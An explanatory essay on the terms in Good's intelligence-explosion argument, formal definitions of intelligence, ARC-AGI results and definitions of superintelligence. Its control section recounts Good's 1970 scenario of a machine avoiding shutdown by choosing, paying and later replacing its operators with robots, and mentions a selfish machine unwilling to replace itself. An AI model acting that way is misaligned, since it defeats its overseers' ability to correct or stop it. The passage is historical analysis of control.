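# Superintelligence, Intelligence Amplification and the Intelligence Explosion: What the Terms Mean

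## Good's 1965 argument and the terms it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which intelligent systems design more intelligent successors, so that intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. The term comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician who worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. People now use it mostly in discussing artificial intelligence (AI), especially what happens when AI systems help build other AI systems. Good's argument is a few sentences long and depends on a handful of terms, most of which he left undefined.

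The standard statement of the intelligence explosion argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper grew out of two talks, in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Much of it concerns the brain. Good wanted to explain how groups of nerve cells could hold meaning and support recall, because he thought nobody could design a very intelligent machine without understanding human thought better. The intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning.

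Parts of the idea are older than Good's 1965 argument. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of such arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a closely related one from lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann held that below a certain level of complexity, an automaton can build only simpler automata. Above that level, each could build others "of higher potentialities than itself", and the process could become "explosive". Good wrote in 1959 that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

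Three years later, Good gave more detail in a short 1962 piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a further small percentage would buy "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine".

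### The argument in steps

Good's 1965 argument begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The steps below set out his reasoning in order and include one that he did not write down in the original paragraph.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
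3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, on one condition, which concerns control.

Step 4 is the addition. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument contains an implicit claim that the design step can be repeated, so that AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃. Without repetition, there is one improved machine and no explosion. Good plainly had repetition in mind, since he predicts in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. Later restatements tend to make it explicit. In Chalmers's *The Singularity*, for example, each generation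 of machines creates a more intelligent one.

Good's argument is conditional on somebody building an ultraintelligent machine, and it contains no reason to think that anybody will. Good separately thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both forecasts were wrong, but that does not affect the six steps of the argument.

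### What each step rests on

"Intellectual activity" has to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If it covers only thinking (having ideas, calculating, drawing up plans), a machine could surpass every engineer at it and still have to wait weeks for a trial version to finish running on expensive computers. If it covers everything an engineer does to get a working design, including trials, step 2 holds, but step 1 requires much more of the machine.

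The argument uses very little of Good's definition. His machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, including poetry and diplomacy, but steps 2 to 4 require only that it be better at designing machines. The steps would also apply to a system that was far better than people at designing machines and mediocre at everything else, though it would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates the two cases. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Quickly, There's No Time*, it distinguishes a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which can take over AI research, from a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work.

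The word "surpass" doesn't specify how the machine is ahead or whom it is ahead of. It might find designs that no person would ever find, or it might find the same designs as a person, but in an hour rather than a month. Good wrote "any man", which compares the machine with one person at a time, however gifted. But large teams design modern computers, and a machine could outperform each member of a team without outperforming the team as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead write that an intelligence explosion leads to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

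In step 3, Good did not specify what "better" machines are better than, or what they are better at. If he meant better than the machines people design, the step follows directly from the first two. But the explosion requires the new machine to be better than the machine that designed it. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than itself. This argument assumes that people designed the first machine by their own efforts, and that a better designer produces a better result, rather than the same result sooner or at lower cost.

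In 1962, Good asked for a "more economical and larger" machine. A cheaper machine is an improvement, and a larger one may be, but neither is necessarily more intelligent. For the steps to repeat, each machine has to be better at designing the next one, because other improvements do not feed back into the process.

"Explosion" is the only word Good explained, though he did so in the 1962 piece and about something slightly different. There he predicted an "explosive development in science", and in a note he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". That definition concerns speed. In 1965 he applied the word to intelligence, and his claim also concerned level, since people would be left far behind. Either can happen without the other. Science might advance at an unprecedented rate because there are very many machines of ordinary ability, or machine intelligence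 might rise far above ours over several centuries. Machines repeatedly designing better successors would not guarantee either outcome. If each successor brings half the gain of the one before it, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, however many rounds follow.

In step 3 the machine *could* design better machines, while in step 5 there *would* "unquestionably" be an explosion. For the second to follow from the first, the machine or the people in charge of it must decide to go ahead. Good had already recognized this problem in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested allowing it to improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds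 on" that no such ceiling exists.

### The condition about control

The sixth step is the most famous and the one that people most often misquote, by leaving out its proviso. Good wrote that people could stop inventing after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

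People often leave out this clause when they quote Good. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on this same problem of control, ends the quotation just before it, as does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*. A Gizmodo article complained that most people omit both this clause and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Together, the two show that Good thought the machine was necessary but did not take its obedience for granted.

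Good made the machine's docility a condition only of step 6, that people can stop inventing and leave the rest to the machine. On his account, the explosion in step 5 comes whether or not the machine is docile. His wording is also odder than it first looks, because the machine itself is supposed to tell people how to control it.

In 1970, Good returned to the problem of controlling such a machine, in a passage that Muehlhauser's timeline reproduces. Some people had proposed being ready to switch off its power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

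### Some vocabulary of present-day AI

Good wrote about "machines". The current debate has a more detailed vocabulary, and a few of its terms recur throughout.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts, example by example, until the program gives useful outputs. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude take in text and produce text. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. It picks an action, such as running a piece of code, reads the result, and picks the next action. The software around the model, called its harness, makes this possible by giving it tools, memory and instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with one another and with people.

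Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a human can. An AGI need only match people, whereas Good's "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses the cleverest of them. The term "superintelligence" has largely replaced Good's, and it usually refers, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014, to an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

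Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means repeatedly using AI to build better AI. Ord deliberately uses the term broadly. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. An engineer who has a model write part of the code for the next model is therefore already taking part in RSI. The gains may explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or quickly fizzle out.

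### Why the definitions matter in late 2026

*Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reports that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are racing to automate their own research. Anthropic says that AI carried out 26% of its research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and has guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Some of the disagreement is about facts. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) points out that METR relied on data that are not public, and the technology writer Ramez Naam had argued shortly before, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026),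 that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. If everyone accepted METR's figure, recursive self-improvement would be under way on Ord's broad definition, but Mowshowitz would not say that it had "clearly begun in earnest" until people were increasingly out of the loop and each advance was bringing on the next one faster. According to the Korean journalist Jeong (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, a group of 22 researchers, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describe an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of technical progress into months. Doubling the speed would compress two years into only one. The headline reporting their warning, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), treats self-improvement as still to come, although on Ord's definition it has already started. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project,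 who takes METR's estimate seriously, expects the explosion in 2027.

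## Competing definitions of intelligence

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with people, so he did not have to settle what intelligence is. But the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each machine is more intelligent than the one before it, requires a way to rank machines by intelligence, including machines that resemble neither people nor one another. Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed many definitions that might provide such a ranking, but which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the definition used.

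### What some 70 definitions have in common

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are very short. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems".

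Legg and Hutter picked out three features that recur in the list. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition does not mention learning or understanding, but Legg and Hutter regard both as implicit because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments.

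They also hold that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing. That is fair for much of the list, but some definitions differ in substance. Anne Anastasi thought of intelligence as a composite of several functions, whereas Arthur Jensen identified it with one general factor common to every kind of performance. V. A. C. Henmon counted the knowledge a person already has as well as the capacity for more, so a learned but slow person might outrank a quick one who knows little. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, counts only adaptation with *insufficient* knowledge and resources. The formal measures also differ mainly in whether they treat intelligence as a single quantity and whether they take knowledge and resources into account.

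### The general factor g

Jensen's general factor, which psychologists write as *g*, is based on a pattern in human test scores. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. The same is true of the parts of an intelligence test. People with large vocabularies are, on average, also better at rotating shapes in their heads, continuing number series and repeating digits backwards. The correlations are far from perfect, but nearly all are positive. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find the single underlying variable that best accounts for this shared variation, and that variable is *g*. Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that continues a pattern, are among the tests that track *g* most closely.

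Intelligence tests do measure something, since a person's scores are stable over time and predict academic performance well (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007).

But *g* describes differences among people. It appears because certain abilities are correlated across people, whose brains are built on much the same plan. Machines' abilities need not be correlated. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but has no vocabulary. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts. A factor analysis of many machines' scores might find no general factor, or one that mostly reflected how much each developer had spent.

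An IQ score is also relative by design, since it places a person within a distribution whose average is 100. Legg and Hutter reject relative scores for machines because machines' performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and their population changes as technology advances. They also argue that anyone who scores an IQ test assumes the test-taker is not just a collection of specialized programs for answering IQ questions. That is safe to assume about a person, but a computer could be just such a collection and still get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else.

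### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter therefore wanted a measure that made no reference to people. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns exchanging signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player will eventually notice if the coins are heavily biased and change its guess. The framework needs no separate description of the agent's goal because the environment determines what earns a reward.

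The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
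- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on one fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
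- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's score.

Kolmogorov complexity (K) depends mostly on how much pattern something has, and little on its size. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program with a loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because almost any program that produces it must contain it.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58, which the tester would mark wrong.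 When simple environments have more weight, agents that choose the simple explanation do better on average.

The resulting ranking can be surprising. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below a crude learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, then takes the most promising action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue fails in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that some learning algorithms may not be far behind us, because much of the human brain is set up for human senses.

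No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this. They offer Υ as a definition and suggest that testing an agent on a large random sample of environments could approximate it.

### How the order of two agents can flip

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, and a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

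| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), which is about 0.244, so the specialist is slightly more intelligent by this measure.

These complexities hold only for one reference machine, because the length of a program depends on which instructions the computer has built in. An operation that takes one instruction on one machine may take several on another. Suppose that on a second machine the simple environment takes 3 bits to describe, while the other two take as many as before. The weight of the simple environment falls from 1/4 to 1/8. The specialist now scores 0.125, and the generalist scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.169.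 The generalist is now the more intelligent of the two, although neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how far K can vary between reference machines. Any universal computer can simulate any other if it first loads a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. A few extra bits hardly matter in a program of many thousands, but they matter more for Υ, where K appears in an exponent. Ten extra bits cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold, and the size of the cut can vary greatly between environments. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as people used simple reference machines.

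Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but no agent has a higher Υ when Υ is measured with AIXI's own reference machine.

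Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as repeating the same loop for a modest reward, and construct a reference machine that gives very high weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the agent first departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine will follow the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it gets no evidence that departing would have been harmless. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such an AIXI may be right only a third of the time, worse than guessing at random.

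An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Conversely, every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores just short of the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Another of Leike and Hutter's theorems shows that, across the full set of computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Such an agent would rank higher under any set of weights. But if two agents ever act differently while reward is still available, then for each of them some environment gives it full reward from then on and gives the other none. Some reference machine could therefore reverse the order of any such pair, so the flip between the specialist and the generalist does not depend on numbers chosen to produce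 it.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. Markus Müller had tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines can imitate one another, but the stable probability distribution he sought does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but someone has to choose the standard. Imitation in this direction is also easy. A machine that holds AIXI to a particular policy whenever AIXI expects a reward above 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine.

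*Universal Intelligence* suggested using such natural machines, while *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives up the single score. It treats two agents as candidates in an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. This also addresses a second complaint, that simple environments dominate Υ. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet together they make almost no difference to an agent's score. However, the comparisons are even harder to compute than Υ, and the method still requires an arbitrary choice, now about which coalitions of environments win the election.

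Machines can still be compared, but a single ranking reflects a decision about which tasks matter and how much. People make the same decision when they rank AI models by their average score on a dozen benchmarks, but with a shorter list of tasks and weights they set by hand.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They want machines to be efficient, but treat efficiency as separate from intelligence.

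François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. This efficiency depends on the skill the system reaches, its priors (what it had built in from the start), its experience (what it has met in training), and how far the test situations differ from anything it has prepared for. Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, so its skill reveals little about how it would cope with something new.

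*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly describes Chollet's measure of intelligence as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Chollet's own formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two systems learn a new game to the same standard, and that, in invented units, the generalisation difficulty is 12 for both and each began with 2 units of relevant built-in knowledge. The quick learner needed 4 units of experience, which gives 12 / (2 + 4) = 2. The slow learner needed 22, which gives 12 / (2 + 22) = 0.5. By this measure, the quick learner is four times as intelligent on this task, even though both systems now play equally well.

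Universal intelligence rewards fast learning too, since an agent that learns slowly collects less reward on the way, but it makes no deduction for knowledge the agent was given in advance. If programmers gave an agent the solution to every simple environment, its Υ would be very high, while Chollet's measure would count their help against it. The two definitions can therefore rank a heavily prepared system and one that starts with little knowledge but learns quickly in opposite orders, even if everybody agrees on the tasks.

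Chollet's proposal captures some of what people often mean by intelligence, particularly when they call a child bright, but probably not all of it. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with almost the same title as Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. An old physician who diagnoses rare diseases at a glance would strike most people as intelligent even if she no longer learned quickly.

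The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires quantifying everything relevant that was built into a system or that it encountered in training. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model trained on trillions of words.

The two definitions also give different descriptions of an intelligence explosion. If each AI system in a series were better than the last at designing its successor, but only because developers had given it more training data, Chollet would see growing skill without growing intelligence. Good's loop would still run, because it needs only skill at designing machines. Chollet's distinction would begin to matter when the design work required ideas unlike anything in the data, since developers cannot supply examples of what nobody has done yet.

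### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published his definition together with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, says in *ARC-AGI Series* that the test is meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns each "before" into its "after", then apply it to a new "before" grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle.

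Every part of this design corresponds to a term in Chollet's formula. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one helps little with the next. The few example pairs fix how much experience the task itself supplies. The tasks assume only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects hold together, how to count, and what is inside or outside a shape. If people and machines start with about the same priors and see the same examples, a difference in score should reflect a difference in efficiency.

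For about five years, language models did very badly on the ARC-AGI test. Then, in December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but drops tasks that a program could solve by trying enormous numbers of candidate rules. It adds tasks in which several rules interact or the right rule depends on the context. It includes only tasks that at least two members of the public solved within two attempts in testing. The leading models scored in the low single digits at its release. OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and two months later Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.6% for a slower system, Gemini 3 Deep Think. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, tests learning in small interactive games.

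These gains might come from more efficient learning or from more computation. The two results for o3 show that more computation can raise a score, since the same model, given the same examples, scored almost 12 percentage points higher with 172 times as much computation. Chollet's ratio does not penalise this, because its denominator includes priors and experience but not computation. Somebody who thinks an intelligent person should not need a thousand attempts would want to add a term for computation.

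Brute force explains less of the later progress on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $16 a task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher at about $1. But these prices cover only the computation done during the test, not training, and developers can train a model on millions of generated grid puzzles. A model trained this way has much more relevant experience than the few example pairs in each task. Since developers publish little about their training data, outsiders cannot work out the denominator of Chollet's formula. The scores are good evidence that models can now infer an unfamiliar rule cheaply from a handful of examples, but they show little about how much preparation that ability required, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

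### Whether humans are general

Chollet wanted machines to approach "human-like general intelligence". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that this phrase is a contradiction. They argue that evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to survival, and that people mistake these for the full range of tasks because they cannot perceive the others. Walking feels easier than chess to people, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Computers beat him comfortably, and programs that can do so are no longer particularly difficult to write.

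Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view, the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and would not help the objection even if true, because people have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

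Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits, while his critics are describing what it can learn within its actual limits. That a brain can learn to solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems is weaker evidence of narrowness than it seems. Most possible problems have no pattern to find, so every finite system is narrow by that standard, including any superintelligence. Chess is better evidence that human intelligence is narrow, because it is a well-structured task that people have worked hard at for centuries, and even the best players fall far short of what is possible.

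Goldfeder and colleagues go on to test existing definitions of AGI and intelligence against three requirements. A definition should describe something feasible, it should be consistent, and there should be a way to measure progress towards it. They find that each of the well-known definitions fails at least one:

- Legg and Hutter's fails on feasibility, since no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments.
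- Chollet's fails on consistency, because he allows that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense.
- OpenAI's, which refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fails on measurement, because the list of tasks to check would never stop growing.

The objection to Legg and Hutter is the weakest of these. It relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, roughly that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem assumes all problems count equally, while their weights favour simple ones. A finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight, so a finite agent does not have to handle infinitely many. A scale can also be useful for comparison even if nothing reaches the top. The complaint about Chollet is about his use of the word "general", not his measure. Goldfeder and colleagues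 describe their own proposal as closest to his.

They call that proposal superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. SAI is measured by how quickly the system learns new skills. They do not expect one system to be best at everything. Resources used for one task are not available for another, and training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made its breakthrough by concentrating on that one problem. They argue that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AI systems.

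The case for specialists is reasonable, but SAI is hard to define precisely. A system that could learn to surpass people at *any* human task would be very general, at least in what it could learn, and many people would call it an AGI. The measure also needs a list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict it to tasks with "utility" but leave open what counts as useful because they say their argument does not depend on it, though any ranking of systems would. If one system learns languages in an hour and laboratory work in a month, and another does the reverse, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts, just as somebody had to choose a reference machine for Υ. Measuring only speed also omits the deduction for priors and experience that Chollet thought essential, so a system already trained on a very similar task would do well because it would adapt almost at once.

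### Three conceptions in one argument

An argument about intelligence can go wrong if it switches definitions partway through, even if each definition is acceptable. One critic says Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes this mistake, using "intelligence" in three senses. Sometimes it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Sometimes it means general mental effectiveness, a single quantity that a system can have more or less of. And sometimes it means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

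The charge matters most for the intelligence explosion. Like Good, Bostrom reasons that a machine that surpasses people in general would also surpass them at building AI. Here intelligence means the whole range of human abilities. He then treats intelligence as a single number whose growth rate depends on its present level, which can produce exponential growth. The critic argues that if intelligence is a mixture of many separate abilities, there is no one variable to put into the equation. If it is a single general quantity, something like IQ, a machine might have a great deal of it and still be useless at building AI.

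The same critic finds a similar shift in two other parts of the book. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire powers that include persuasion, hacking and scientific research, which is plausible if intelligence covers everything that people can do. He also holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, even one as absurd as making as many paperclips as possible. That is easiest to accept if intelligence means only skill at finding means to ends. The critic thinks such a goal would be unlikely to survive if intelligence also includes reflecting on one's aims and on what makes a life good. But many people have been thoughtful about literature or morals and still pursued terrible ends.

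A defender of the explosion argument can answer that a few underlying factors may account for most reasoning ability, or that an AI could improve in several respects at once. The critic replies that the first answer is mere speculation and that the second makes the argument much weaker. The critic goes too far on the second, because exponential growth does not require a single quantity. Suppose an AI's skill at programming improves at a rate proportional to its skill at planning experiments, and vice versa. Both skills then grow exponentially, though neither is intelligence as a whole. With many abilities, however, the defender needs evidence that the ones used in designing AI improve one another, and that no ability the work depends on lags behind. Anyone who gives the whole collection a single number and calls it "intelligence" assumes this without providing the evidence.

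## What makes an intellect a superintelligence

Superintelligence can be defined by comparing a system with people in one domain after another, without a single scale of intelligence. Nick Bostrom took this approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most other definitions also specify which people a system must surpass, by how much, and in what range of domains. These criteria vary, so a system could be a superintelligence under one definition and fall well short under another.

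### Bostrom's definition, clause by clause

An "intellect" can be made of anything. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) already allowed for a digital computer, a group of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. It excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because Bostrom did not regard them as intellects. It also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In the 2014 book, Bostrom explained that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but that his subject was what could bring about a superintelligence and what would follow. Erler and Müller quote this passage in *AI as IA* (2025).

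The definition is easier to apply because it leaves out consciousness and how a system is built. Mathematicians can check whether a machine's proofs are better than theirs, but there is no agreed test for whether it experiences anything. This also means that a system with no inner life could count as a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks real intelligence requires more than performance can still use the definition to discuss what a system can do, which is all that Good's argument depends on.

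The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence itself. A machine that beat everybody at everything would be more intelligent than people on nearly any definition, so he doesn't need one for clear cases. The omission matters when a system is far ahead of people at some things and behind at others, as every AI system so far has been.

"Greatly exceeds" comes with no figure. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes a ladder of levels for AI, supplies one. It compares an AI agent with teams of human experts on several families of tasks, and for each family it calculates a margin:

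m = (q_A − q_H) / σ

Here q_A is the average quality of the agent's work, q_H is that of the experts' work, and σ is the standard error of the difference, which is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If m reaches a chosen threshold, such as 2, the agent counts as superhuman in that family. The agent's coverage is the share of families in which it counts as superhuman.

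This margin shows how sure one can be that the agent is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the agent's work is on average one point better than the experts' on a 100-point scale, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. On 100 tasks, σ is 10/10 = 1, so m is 1 and the agent fails. On 400 such tasks, σ is 10/20 = 0.5, so m is 2 and the agent passes, although it is no better than before. An agent can therefore pass with a one-point lead, even though Bostrom's "greatly" requires a large one.

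Whether a system is ahead in "virtually all domains of interest" depends on how one divides the domains. Suppose a system surpasses everybody in 40 branches of mathematics but not in ten other fields, among them law, teaching and negotiation. If each branch of mathematics is a domain, the system is ahead in 40 out of 50, or 80%. If mathematics is a single domain, it is ahead in one out of 11, or about 9%. A coverage score that counts every family of tasks equally has the same weakness, as does the universal intelligence measure, because somebody has to choose its weights.

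Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, try to avoid an arbitrary list of abilities by using psychology to divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, the researchers would compare an AI system's performance with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

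The method is meant for AGI and is less useful for identifying superintelligence. A system could score at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties and still be worse at physics than the world's best physicist, who is probably not in the sample of people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

Bostrom's 2014 definition compares a superintelligence with "humans", which is less clear than his earlier wording. In 1998 he required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Without the word "best", the 2014 version could cover a system that is far better than typical people but worse than many specialists at their own work.

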